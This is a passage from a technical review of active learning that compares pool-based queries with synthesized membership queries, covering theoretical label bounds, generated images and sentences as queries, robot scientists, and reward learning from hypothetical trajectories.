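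Käding and colleagues' own method reached 93.21% on the digits and 87.79% on the faces. It favours items that resemble many others in the pool, because images of a real category tend to cluster, while the same accidental noise rarely appears twice. It also estimates how likely the annotator is to reject an item and lowers the item's score accordingly.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide when people can answer the questions easily. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a wide variety of active learning methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets, and found that the methods did no better than random selection. The methods tended to select groups of questions that the models failed to learn from, such as questions about text in an image or questions that required outside knowledge. A person may be able to read the sign in a photograph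 and answer correctly, but the label doesn't help if the model can't learn to read signs from it. Active learning became much more efficient as the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool.

Real inputs on the intended boundary are harder to handle. Mazzoni and colleagues count a 7 with a very short upper bar as irrelevant if it looks like a 1, just as they would a smudge. A relevance classifier trained on such rejections will steer the learner away from both. This makes sense for smudges, but the finished rule will still have to label badly written 7s. Avoiding them during training makes the queries easier to answer, but leaves the learner with fewer labeled examples of the inputs it is most likely to misclassify.

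## What does a learner lose when it may only choose among existing examples?

Choosing among real inputs makes most questions readable, but it can greatly increase the number of labels a learner needs, depending on the concept. A single cut-off requires no increase, because bisecting a sorted pool takes about as many labels as bisecting the whole interval. For a straight boundary in the plane, Wang and Dughmi show that a pool learner may need about 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while a learner that may query any point needs about log(1/ε).

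### A thousand points on a circle

Wang and Dughmi explain the difference with points on a convex curve, such as a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from all the others by cutting a thin slice off the edge.

Suppose a pool consists of 1,000 equally common points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A line perpendicular to the radius through one of these points separates that point from all the others, and the concept is everything on that point's side of the line. The learner knows all this and only has to find out which point it is.

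When a pool learner queries one point and the answer is "no", that rules out the point but gives no information about its neighbours, since a line could isolate any of them just as easily. The learner has to check the points one by one, which takes about 500 queries on average and 999 at worst. It can't stop early, because a rule that misclassifies the isolated point has an error of at least 1/1000.

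A learner that may ask about any point can use the region outside the circle. The slice inside the circle is tiny, but the line extends past the circle in both directions, and everything on the far side of the line belongs to the concept. If the learner asks about a point 100 units from the centre, the answer is "yes" for 497 of the 1,000 possible lines and "no" for the other 503, so either answer rules out about half of the candidates. By asking about other directions at the same distance, the learner can reduce 503 candidates to 252, then 126, and so on, until it finds the right line after ten questions. For a million points it would need twenty questions, compared with up to 999,999 for the pool learner.

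The useful queries in this example are far from any real input. That doesn't matter if a computer calculates the answers. But if the inputs were images, a point this far out would have pixel values that no screen can display.

Wang and Dughmi also prove that about log(1/ε) queries are enough for any straight boundary in the plane and any distribution of inputs. Their learner first collects enough unlabelled inputs to represent the distribution, then works out all their labels without asking about most of them. It relies on the fact that if the corners of a triangle have the same label, everything inside does too:

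1. The learner finds a centre such that any line through it has at least a third of the points on each side. It draws a large square around this centre that encloses all the points.
2. It queries the four corners. If three of them have the same label, so does the triangle between them, which covers half the square and at least a third of the points.
3. If the corners split two against two, the learner queries the centre and the midpoints of the two sides whose ends have different labels. This settles at least a twelfth of the points.
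4. It repeats the procedure on the points that remain.

Each round takes at most seven queries. For 1,000 points, the proof guarantees success within about 80 rounds, or 560 queries, which is only moderately better than checking every point. For a million points, it guarantees success within about 1,100 queries. The saving is therefore much larger when the learner needs a very low error.

### The star number

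Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, identified the property that makes some concepts hard for a pool learner. The property concerns sets of inputs where, for each input, some concept disagrees with a single baseline concept on that input and agrees with it on all the others in the set. The *star number* is the size of the largest such set.

When the points are on the circle, the baseline can be a line that cuts off none of them. For each point, another line can flip only that one, however many points there are, so the star number is infinite. For a cut-off on a number line, the star number is only 2. Among any three numbers, at least two are on the same side of the baseline cut-off, and moving the cut-off far enough to flip the more distant one also flips the nearer one.

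Hanneke and Yang proved that when all labels are correct, a pool learner needs only about log(1/ε) labels to reach error ε if the star number is finite. If the star number is infinite, some distributions require at least about 1/ε labels, so choosing from the pool is hardly better than labelling random examples.

| Concept | Star number | Labels when choosing from a pool | Labels when any query is allowed |
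|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 2 | about log(1/ε) | about log(1/ε) |
| Interval at least 0.1 wide, inputs from 0 to 1 | 20 to 22 | about log(1/ε) | about log(1/ε) |
| Interval of any width | Infinite | about 1/ε | about 1/ε |
| Straight boundary in the plane | Infinite | about 1/ε | about log(1/ε) |

Wang and Dughmi's article uses the same symbol for linear classifiers in one dimension and in several, so at one point it appears to give two different rates for choosing from a pool. The log(1/ε) rate must refer to one dimension, as they state in their comments on the result. That reading also agrees with Hanneke and Yang's star numbers.

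Inventing queries doesn't always help a learner find an interval. The interval may be so short that it contains only one of 1,000 points. Unlike the region beyond a line, it doesn't widen farther out, so the learner can't find it by querying distant points. A query between two points will almost always get a "no" and rule out very little. But if the interval is at least 0.1 wide, one of the eleven numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 must fall inside it. The learner can query those numbers to find a point in the interval, then find both ends by bisection.

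The star number can't predict which concepts become easy to learn when any query is allowed, since intervals and straight boundaries both have an infinite star number. Wang and Dughmi tried replacing it with the number of labelled points that a teacher who knows the concept would have to show a learner. But they constructed a class of concepts for which two points are always enough to teach, and which a learner still can't find quickly by asking. They conjecture, but have not proved, that ease of learning depends on whether a fixed number of queries can always halve the remaining possibilities.

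The rates in the table assume correct labels. Hanneke and Yang also studied pool learners whose labels become less reliable near the boundary. When many inputs have nearly random labels, the star number hardly matters, and all classes with the same VC dimension (a standard measure of how varied a class of concepts is) need roughly the same number of labels. A pool learner still needs fewer labels than one that uses random examples, at least for low enough error rates. Human labellers are often inconsistent about borderline cases, so the difference between easy and hard classes may be smaller for them than in the table.

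### When one label is rare

The points on the circle are an especially bad case for a pool learner. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies inputs from a Gaussian distribution, which are not arranged this way. If the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, both labels are equally common, and earlier researchers had shown that a pool learner needs only about d × log(1/ε) labels in d dimensions.

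The gap returns when the boundary is off-centre and one label is rare. If a share p of the inputs has the rare label, a learner that picks inputs blindly needs about 1/p labels to find the first rare example. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so one rare example gives the pool learner little help in finding the next. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the learner needs about 1/p labels for each rare example until it has about d of them and their average points in a useful direction, which takes about d/p labels in total.

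With membership queries, the learner has to search for the rare label only once. It then positions the boundary with a number of queries roughly proportional to d. For 100 dimensions (d = 100) and a label that occurs once in 1,000 inputs (p = 0.001), d/p is 100,000 and 1/p + d is 1,100. Both bounds also contain logarithmic factors, which narrow the gap considerably in an example of this size, but the gap widens as d grows.

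A bigger pool helps very little. The pool learner's bound is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the pool's size, so going from a million inputs to a trillion would only halve it. Cancelling the factor of d would take roughly 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30. A pool that large would cover the space so densely that choosing from it would be much the same as inventing queries.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also explain why asking about distant points can easily fail. With a perfect oracle, a learner could find the rare label quickly by asking about points far outside the thin shell that contains nearly all Gaussian inputs. But the labels of those points could all be wrong without noticeably changing the error rate on real inputs, so even a tiny amount of noise can make the queries useless.

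Their algorithm works even when no straight boundary fits the labels exactly. Its final error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error that any straight boundary could achieve, plus ε. This is encouraging for human oracles, because the guarantee would still hold if a person gave meaningless answers about inputs that almost never occur. However, the person would have to give mostly sensible answers about invented inputs inside the shell. The proof also assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which images of digits do not.

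### Why invented queries can't replace random examples

An older result seems to contradict these savings. Eisenberg (1992) proved that membership queries can't significantly reduce the total number of examples, random and invented combined, needed for PAC learning. The proof appears in *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples*, a master's thesis that includes joint work with Ronald Rivest.

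Bisection can't show how many real inputs fall in the remaining gap, however narrow it is. If 1% of all real inputs share a single value in that gap, the learner can discover this only by drawing random examples, and it needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing that value.

For any class in which every concept has others arbitrarily close to it, the learner needs about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Such classes include cut-offs, rectangles and straight boundaries in any number of dimensions.

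Wang and Dughmi's result is compatible with this because they count only labels, not unlabelled inputs. Their learner still needs more than 1/ε random inputs, but it queries the labels of only a few points. Inventing queries therefore saves effort when labels are hard to get and unlabelled inputs are easy to get, which is also when a pool is suitable. Freund and colleagues cite a 1990 version of Eisenberg and Rivest's result as a reason to filter a stream of inputs instead of constructing them.

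Eisenberg found an exception for learners that know something about the distribution in advance. If a learner knows that the probability of any stretch of the interval is at most s times its length, it can locate a cut-off with log₂(s/ε) queries and no random examples. For s = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is ten queries. The same knowledge hardly helps a learner that has only random examples, which would still need more than 75 of them at δ = 0.05.

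### Computed functions and simulators as oracles

The savings are easiest to obtain when a program answers the queries, as in Baum and Lang's 1990 tests. Chen and colleagues mention an attacker who wants to learn how a classifier behaves in order to evade it. The classifier labels any input in the right format, however strange, and the label is correct by definition because the attacker is trying to learn the classifier's own behaviour.

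Their method finds a hyperplane through the origin by combining dimensions two at a time. It uses bisection to find the direction of the hyperplane's perpendicular within the plane of two dimensions, then treats that direction as a single dimension and combines it with another, until only one direction is left. With d dimensions, this takes d − 1 searches. If the answers contain no errors, their bounds imply that 288 queries are enough for 25 dimensions and an error of at most 0.1 in the final direction (a vector of length 1). For 1,000 dimensions, the bounds give about 18,000 queries, which a program could answer but are too many for a person.

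A simulator can play the same role when the task is, for example, to find which settings make a design fail. It returns a result for any settings it accepts, but the result is reliable only where the simulation matches reality. A learner that picks unusual settings may find errors in the simulator instead of facts about the design.

### The robot scientist

In a physical experiment, the outcome determines the label. The best-known example is the robot scientist that Settles describes. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports how Ross King and colleagues used it to work out which yeast genes are responsible for which steps in making aromatic amino acids, a group of protein building blocks.

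Each yeast mutant lacked a gene. If yeast needs that gene to make some compound, the mutant should fail to grow on a basic medium but grow when that compound is added. The system used each result to decide which hypotheses to keep, and considered cost when choosing the next experiment.

This strategy cost a hundredth as much as random selection, which is a weak baseline, and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment. It was also competitive with people who chose experiments for the same task. Neither cost comparison measures what a learner loses by choosing queries instead of inventing them, because no competing strategy was limited to experiments that somebody had already prepared.

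King's group commissioned the robot Adam only at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, although *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* attributes this work to Adam. Adam's task was to find the genes for known yeast enzymes that nobody had matched to a gene. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses, and that the researchers confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

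Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. This is fast for a laboratory but slow for some query algorithms. At 1,000 answers a day, Baum's algorithm would take about two months to get the 60,000 or so answers it would need for a network with thirty hidden units.

*Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* describes Eve, a later robot from the same line of work, which identified possible drugs against the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Other groups have built "self-driving laboratories" that also select and run their own experiments. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* lists a 2021 system that optimised a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. This system could likewise test combinations that nobody had tried, although its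 queries were not strictly membership queries because each experiment returned a measurement instead of a yes or no.

### Can an experiment fail to give an answer?

Unlike a person, a physical process can respond to an input without recognising it, and its boundary doesn't depend on anyone's criteria. Repeating an experiment also averages out noise if the errors are independent.

However, an experiment can still fail to provide a useful label, in ways that resemble the problems with human oracles:

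- **The query may be impossible to carry out.** If yeast can't live without a certain gene, deleting it leaves no strain to test. Adam's *Supporting Online Material* reports that its model of yeast metabolism predicted lethal deletions about as well as the best alternative models, so a system of this kind could avoid many such queries.
- **The result may be borderline.** A strain may grow slowly instead of normally or not at all. Somebody then has to decide how much growth counts as a "yes", which brings human judgement back in.
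- **The result may have the wrong cause.** A strain may fail to grow because the robot dispensed too little of a nutrient or the sample was already dead. Repetition will expose an occasional slip, but not a badly calibrated instrument.
- **The result may be correct but misleading.** If two genes can do the same job, deleting either one may leave the yeast growing normally. The learner could conclude that neither gene matters, and repeating the experiment would give the same result every time. It would have to delete both genes to find out.

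Even a perfect experiment can replace a person only when the concept is a physical fact, such as whether a strain grows. Whether an image counts as a 5 depends on how people read it, so the relevant experiment is to show the image to people.

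## Can invented examples be made natural enough to label?

When only a person can supply the label, a learner that invents its queries must invent ones people can read. Researchers have tried making small changes to real examples, generating inputs with a model trained on real data, and asking about the real example closest to an invented one. These methods have made invented inputs much easier to recognise, but there is less evidence that they make borderline inputs easier to label.

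### Changing a few features of a real example

In *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade cite Lang and Baum's experiment as their reason for restricting what a learner may ask. They call a query *r-local* if it differs from some example in the learner's random sample in at most r features. At r = 0 the learner has only its random examples, and at r = n, the total number of features, it may ask about anything. Their example is a program that learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record that the program invents from scratch may look like gibberish to a doctor, but the doctor can probably make sense of a real record with a few altered entries.

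Even one change can be very informative. Suppose a string's label depends on whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping one bit changes the label exactly when that bit is in the subset, so the learner can find the whole subset by testing each bit in turn. The method also works when some labels are wrong at random. If 20% are wrong, two strings that differ only in one bit will have different labels 68% of the time if that bit is in the subset and 32% of the time if it isn't, so the learner can tell which by comparing enough pairs. Learning such a rule from random examples with errors is notoriously difficult.

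*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016), a follow-up to Bary's thesis, applies 1-local queries to DNF formulas. Take the earlier concept "has wings and feathers, or has fins and scales", and suppose the learner has seen a swan, which is large and has wings and feathers but no fins or scales. It asks about five altered swans:

1. A swan without wings doesn't belong, so wings matter.
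2. A swan without feathers doesn't belong, so feathers matter.
3. A small swan belongs, so size doesn't matter.
4. A swan with fins belongs, and so does a swan with scales, so neither of these matters.

The learner records "wings and feathers" as one alternative of the concept. This works because the swan is an *evident* example, meaning that it satisfies only one alternative and no single change makes it satisfy another. An animal with wings, feathers, fins and scales would mislead the learner, because it still belongs to the concept after any single change, which suggests that no feature matters. The learner therefore checks each alternative against a second batch of real examples and discards any that would accept a negative example. The guarantee holds only if every alternative has a reasonable chance of appearing in an evident example. Without queries, learning these formulas is at least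 as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do.

### Where small changes do not help

For richer concepts, Awasthi and colleagues allow more changes, up to a number that grows as log n, and assume that the input distribution is *locally smooth*, meaning that changing one feature makes an input at most α times rarer or more common, for some fixed α. Their learner can then find, in polynomial time, any concept that can be written as a sum of relatively few products of features. These include decision trees whose depth is logarithmic in n. Simple methods without queries take time that grows like n to the power log n.

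Smoothness formalizes the hope that a slightly altered real example is still fairly natural. If α is 2, changing ten features can make an input at most 1,024 times rarer. Images don't meet this condition for any useful value of α. Smoothness requires every feature to take each of its two values with a probability of at least 1/(1 + α), so a corner pixel that is black in only one image in 10,000 would need an α of at least 9,999. Changing ten pixels could then make an image about 10^40 times rarer.

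Without an assumption about the distribution, most of the benefit of local queries disappears, even for finite automata, which were one of the main successes of unrestricted queries. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* proves that if a learner could learn finite automata or general DNF formulas with n^0.99-local queries, it could also learn them from random examples alone, which is probably intractable. For 1,000 features, n^0.99 is about 933, so local queries may not help even when the learner can change nearly every feature of an example.

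Suppose, for example, that every record stores each fact eleven times, that the copies always agree in real records, and that the concept includes every record whose copies disagree. If a learner changes between one and ten entries in a real record, some copies will disagree, so the answer will always be "yes" and will give no information about the real records.

Imperfect labels also limit the benefit of local queries. Awasthi and colleagues show that when no concept in the class fits all the labels and the inputs are uniformly distributed, a learner whose queries make a fixed number of changes to an example can learn nothing that it couldn't already learn from random examples.

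These theorems assume an oracle that can label any input within reach, so they leave open whether a person could. A local query is limited only in how many features differ from a real example, so even one change can produce a combination that makes no sense. The large, feathered, wingless creature that a human oracle would have to judge under Angluin's method is a 1-local query, since it is a swan with one feature altered. Similarly, changing only the age can turn a 46-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment into a six-year-old with thirty years of employment.

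Images have the opposite problem, in that people can read the queries but their answers give the learner very little information. If a program flips ten of the 784 pixels in a clear 5, the result is a 5 with a few specks, and people will almost always give it the same label as before. Local queries therefore work better on data with a modest number of meaningful features, such as a patient's records, than on pixels.

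### Marking the words that matter in a tweet

Bary tested a related idea on 13,140 tweets, using 8,439 for training. Crowd workers had labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral and marked the words and phrases that expressed a feeling. She treated these marks as a quick substitute for 1-local queries, because asking whether a word matters is much like asking whether the label would change without it.

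She then trained one classifier on all 3,182 words that occurred often enough to be useful, and another on only the 1,391 that somebody had marked. The second did better on new tweets at every size of training set. Its precision on positive tweets (the share of tweets it labelled positive that really were) reached 0.77 with a tenth of the training data. The first reached only 0.71 with all of it, partly because it had treated names such as "nick", "lloyd" and "justin" as evidence of feeling. Choosing the same number of words automatically gave only a small improvement, so the gain came from the people's choices and not just from having fewer words.

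The experiment shows that ordinary people can give a learner more information than a label, and that the extra information is useful. But nobody judged an altered tweet, so it didn't test whether people can answer local queries. It also measured the saving in number of tweets instead of time, and marking words takes longer than choosing one of three labels.

### Rewriting sentences one word at a time

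Zarecki and Markovitch object that Bary and Awasthi's group both apply local queries to lists of features, which a program usually can't turn back into something readable. Their own method edits the sentence itself. Markovitch and two colleagues took a similar approach to images in 2006.

Their program starts with ten labelled sentences. It replaces a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in a model of word meaning, and keeps only edits that preserve the sentence's grammatical structure. In "I want to pet this cat", for example, "dog" is an acceptable replacement for "cat" but "book" is not, although both are nouns. The program searches for about four successive edits that produce a sentence the current classifier labels with low confidence.

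On five classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech, accuracy rose as the learner added these sentences to its training data. The guided search did better than random edits or synonym replacement, and was sometimes competitive with adding real sentences. It also produced more sentences whose label differed from the original's, which are valuable because they isolate the words responsible for the difference.

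However, no person labelled the sentences. Zarecki and Markovitch instead used classifiers trained on each full dataset, with accuracies between 86.2% and 94.5%. A classifier labels any string of words, even nonsense, so the experiment can't show how many of the sentences people would have understood. Those accuracies are also for real sentences, and the classifiers may have made more mistakes on edited ones.

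### Searching inside a generative model

Editing works for text because words, unlike pixels, are meaningful units. An alternative for images is to let the learner construct them only through a model trained on real ones.

Zhu and Bento used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a *latent code*, into an image, and the discriminator tries to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. After training, every code should produce something that resembles a real image. Their method, *generative adversarial active learning*, searches for a code instead of adjusting pixels:

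1. The generator trains on a collection of unlabelled images.
2. A classifier trains on 50 labelled real images. It classifies an image x by the sign of W·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features and W and b are the weights it has learned. The learned boundary is where this score is zero.
3. The learner starts from some code z and adjusts it step by step to minimise |W·φ(G(z)) + b|, where G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z. The image moves towards the learned boundary while remaining something the generator can draw. Restarting from other codes gives other images.
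4. People label ten of these images, the classifier trains again with the new labels, and the search resumes.

Zhu and Bento chose 5s and 7s for their first experiment to match Lang and Baum's. They trained the generator on about 11,000 MNIST images and tested the classifier on digits from a different collection, USPS. With 250 labels, their method reached 76.42% accuracy, compared with 67.87% for randomly selected MNIST images. Random selection reached only 72.00% with 5,000 labels and 70.44% with the whole training set. Extra MNIST labels evidently did little to prepare a classifier for USPS, so random selection was a weak baseline in this test.

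The method did much worse when the test digits also came from MNIST. Its accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels, and Zhu and Bento concede that it needed changes to become competitive. They suspect that the generator kept producing nearly identical images. A generator can do this indefinitely, whereas a learner with a pool uses up the real images near the boundary and has to choose different ones. Wrong answers about borderline digits could also have lowered the accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

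Generated photographs were even harder to label. The labellers could not confidently identify most of the cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses, whose shapes are easier to tell apart. Even then, they asked people to label only the images they could make out. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from an early GAN, and image generators have improved greatly since 2017. The trouble with cats and dogs therefore came from the generators of the time. The search also tends to produce nearly identical queries, and sharper images would not fix that.

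### The 1992 task with better images

In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) gave people a task closer to Lang and Baum's. They showed people a row of images that changed gradually from one class to another and had them mark where the class changed.

Their GAN could also turn a real image into a latent code. The learner picked a real image whose classification was uncertain and drew a line through its code, at a right angle to the learned boundary. It generated images at regular intervals along the line. A 0 might gradually close in the middle and become an 8, without the grey overlap of two digits that blending pixels produces. The person marked where the digit changed, or reported no change, and this also gave the learner a label for the original image.

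In one test, ten people marked the same ten lines for each of three collections. In another, a person answered the first ten queries of the learning process, and Huijser and van Gemert compared the result with ordinary labels for ten images. The accuracies below are averages over those ten queries:

| Images | Lines with no visible change | Typical disagreement between people | Accuracy with marked boundaries | Accuracy with ordinary labels |
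|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 2 of 10 | 4 images | 88% | 85% |
| 0s and 8s in street photographs | 1 of 10 | 1 image | 58% | 57% |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 of 10 | 9 images | 82% | 81% |

This is a much better outcome than in 1992, when the learner would have done better by ignoring the person's clicks, but only the difference for handwritten digits was statistically significant. Each marked line also gave the learner two pieces of information, a boundary point and a label, while an ordinary query gave it one. Huijser and van Gemert acknowledge that their method may not save time.

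The stronger results in the paper come from a simulated oracle, a classifier trained on all the labels. Over 150 queries, its boundary marks raised average accuracy from 79% to 83% on the street photographs and by one or two percentage points on the other collections. When Huijser and van Gemert added random errors of about four images to these marks, the advantage over ordinary labels disappeared for both sets of digits. People typically disagreed by about four images on handwritten digits, so a longer experiment with human answers might have shown little gain there. On the street photographs, where they disagreed by only one image, most of the advantage should remain.

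Better images are probably not the only reason for the improvement since 1992. Baum's algorithm calculates a hyperplane exactly from a set of boundary points, so small errors can tilt it a lot. Huijser and van Gemert's classifier looks for the hyperplane that best fits all the marks and labels together, which limits the effect of one misplaced mark. The lines in their method also pass through different real images instead of starting from small steps around a single point. Measuring how much the images contributed would require running the same method with pixel blends.

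### Generated sentences and a real annotator

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, tried a generative model on text and measured how long people took to answer. They used 1.2 million sentences from film reviews to train a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one turns a sentence into a code of 50 numbers and the other turns a code back into a sentence. The learner started with two labelled phrases, "good movie" and "bad movie". It searched for codes near its learned boundary and turned them into sentences for people to label as positive or negative.

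The first author labelled 500 sentences for each method in each of three runs, and could skip any that were neutral or made no sense. Sentences from different methods appeared in random order, with no sign of which method had produced them.

| Sentences | Skipped | Median time per sentence | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, in random directions along the boundary | 28.1% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words |
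| Generated, in steps along the boundary | 20.9% | 1.9 seconds | 5 words |
| Real, closest to the boundary | 39.0% | 4.2 seconds | 10 words |
| Real, chosen at random | 36.8% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |

The annotator skipped fewer invented sentences than real ones. Real reviews contain many neutral sentences, such as plot summaries, while the generator tended to produce short verdicts such as "a complete mess" and "powerful and moving". At the median speeds, 500 queries would take about 12 minutes with the faster generating method and about 34 minutes with random real sentences.

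Most of this saving seems to come from length. The annotator spent about 0.35 seconds per word on the generated sentences and 0.46 on the random real ones, so short real sentences might have been almost as quick to label. The annotator was also one of the method's designers, and may have recognized the generated sentences by their brevity. The generated sentences still gave a clear advantage in classification when the methods were compared by annotation time. By number of queries, the better of the two generating methods was competitive and the other was the worst of all the methods tested.

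Many of the generated sentences were also not new. Of those that the annotator labelled, only 41% for one method and 51% for the other were absent from the 1.2 million real sentences. When Schumann and Rehbein turned a generated sentence back into a code, it was usually some distance from the code the learner had chosen, and the classifier learned more when it used the new position. For example, "Absolutely terrible!" came from a code near the learner's boundary, but it is easy to label because no person would consider it borderline. Part of the gain in readability therefore came from asking a slightly different question from the one the learner had chosen. The questions were still useful, since sentences from randomly chosen codes gave much worse results.

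### Asking about the nearest real example

A learner can also make this substitution deliberately. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*, proposed calculating the ideal query and then showing the person the real example closest to it. As Schumann and Rehbein describe the procedure, it resembles Baum's search for a hyperplane:

1. The learner averages its positive examples to get one point and its negative examples to get another.
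2. It calculates the midpoint between them, finds the nearest real example in a pool, and asks for that example's label.
3. The answer determines which end of the line moves to the middle. After five rounds, the line is 1/32 of its original length and should cross the boundary.
4. The learner moves away from the line at a right angle, which should keep it near the boundary, and asks about the real example nearest to the new point. It repeats this step to explore other parts of the boundary.

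The person sees only real examples, so the queries are as readable as the pool. Wang, Hu and colleagues report about the same accuracy as pool-based uncertainty sampling, with much less computing time. Their method is faster because the learner works out its queries from the small labelled set instead of evaluating every item in the pool. By these results, the method speeds up choosing from a pool but does not recover the extra power of invented queries.

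The learner's loss depends on how far away the nearest real example is. In the earlier case of 1,000 points on a circle, the answer for a point 100 units from the centre rules out about half of the possible lines. The real example that would replace it is the point on the circle in the same direction, and a "no" for that point rules out only one line in 1,000.

The simplified example with 784 Gaussian numbers has a similar problem. The midpoint between two inputs is about 20 units from each of them and about 34 from a typical third input. Even in a pool of a million inputs, the closest other input would be about 30 units away. The nearest real examples are therefore the two the learner started with, which are already labeled. Real data is usually less scattered than this, especially after a model has reduced it to a short code, so the nearest example will often be a better substitute than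 it is here.

In *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015) present a method of inventing queries that needed less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty sampling to learn a halfspace in 25 dimensions with an estimation error of 0.0001. A learner that returns to real examples may lose this kind of reduction, although it might not be achievable with a human labeler anyway, since such precision requires reliable answers very close to the boundary.

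In Schumann and Rehbein's experiment, the two versions that substituted the nearest real sentence produced the most accurate classifiers for a given number of queries, overtaking the generated sentences after about 200. The pool of 1.2 million real sentences probably contained a suitable one near most of the points. But the annotator needed a median of 4.1 seconds for each real sentence and skipped about 35% of them, so the generated sentences were still the better use of time.

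### Which answers came from people?

The experiments with the most queries mostly avoided using people, and those with people were small or asked about something other than invented inputs.

| Experiment | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Bary | Crowd workers | Sentiment and important words in real tweets |
| Zarecki and Markovitch | Trained classifiers | Labels for edited sentences |
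| Zhu and Bento | An unstated number of people | Labels for generated images |
| Huijser and van Gemert, consistency test | Ten people | Where the class changed on 30 lines |
| Huijser and van Gemert, short learning test | A person | Ten queries per run |
| Huijser and van Gemert, main learning tests | A trained classifier | 150 queries per run |
| Schumann and Rehbein | The first author | 500 sentences per method in each run |

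A simulated oracle can show how much a learner could gain from good answers, but it is a poor guide to whether people can give them, because it has its own precise boundary and never fails to recognise an input. On handwritten digits, Huijser and van Gemert's classifiers averaged 91% accuracy over the first ten queries with simulated boundary marks and 88% with a person's. The averages were 64% with simulated marks and 58% with a person's on the street photographs, and 88% and 82% on shoes and handbags.

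### Is a realistic borderline example easier to judge?

A better generator makes an input easier to recognise, but doesn't settle which label it should get. In the 2025 experiments by Wei's and Deng's groups, diffusion models produced realistic digits and faces, and people still disagreed about many of them. With images like these, far fewer queries would be wasted on pictures that nobody can identify than with the GAN images of 2017. However, both groups were studying how people differ, not trying to train a classifier with fewer labels.

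The digits that people agreed on would make the best queries, since a network could not classify them confidently. Making the other digits look more realistic may only make their ambiguity clearer. Language models should have a similar effect on text. They can write a fluent review where some earlier generators produced broken sentences, but one that praises the acting and condemns the plot is still hard to classify as positive or negative.

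Huijser and van Gemert found that people agreed most on lines with clear images and a sudden change of class. Such lines contain few ambiguous images, so people may have agreed because they had hardly any to judge. The position of the change on these lines depends partly on how the generator arranges its codes. That position can still help the learner, because its classifier works with the same codes.

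People had more difficulty when the change was gradual. Huijser and van Gemert note that when two classes are far apart, many of the images between them may look alike, making it hard to say exactly where one class ends. They suggest that people could instead mark the last image that clearly belongs to one class and the first that clearly belongs to the other. This is similar to learning from Frazier and colleagues' consistently ignorant teacher, where the learner finds the limits of what the teacher is sure about. People could then express their uncertainty instead of having to choose a single point, but Huijser and van Gemert did not test the idea.

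## How can a learner ask about behaviour that has never happened?

In *reward learning*, a person judges or compares stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a car driving, and a program infers from the answers what the person wants. The program produces a *reward function*, a rule that scores an agent's actions, and the agent then tries to earn the highest score.

The inputs here are *trajectories*, which record the situations an agent passes through and the actions it takes. If a learner asks only about trajectories the agent has produced, it will often miss the dangerous cases. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent learning from its own experience has to drive a car off a cliff to learn that it shouldn't.

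Ordinary situations can also leave the person's wishes unclear. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can divert the train onto another track. One rule is to harm as few people as possible, and another is never to steer the train towards anyone. The rules agree whenever the other track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. If the data contain only such cases, no number of labels will show which rule the person holds. The learner has to ask about a train with someone on the other track and more people ahead, even if this has never happened.

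### Building a trajectory to order

Reddy and colleagues call their method ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. The agent explores by taking random actions, with no person involved. The learner uses the recordings to train a likelihood model, which estimates how probable any trajectory is. It multiplies the probability of the starting situation by the probability of each later situation, given the one before it and the action taken.
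2. The learner constructs a trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J(τ) measures how useful the person's answer would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.
3. The person labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The learner retrains a group of neural networks to predict these labels, then constructs new trajectories. The cycle continues until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
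5. The agent plans its actions using the predicted rewards.

There are four versions of J, and the learner constructs a separate query for each. In a car racing game, they led to quite different behaviour:

| What J favours | Purpose | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | To settle uncertain cases | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| High predicted reward | To catch bad behaviour that the networks score highly | Drove along the road and made a turn |
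| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of danger | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Distance from earlier queries | To cover more kinds of behaviour | Stayed still |

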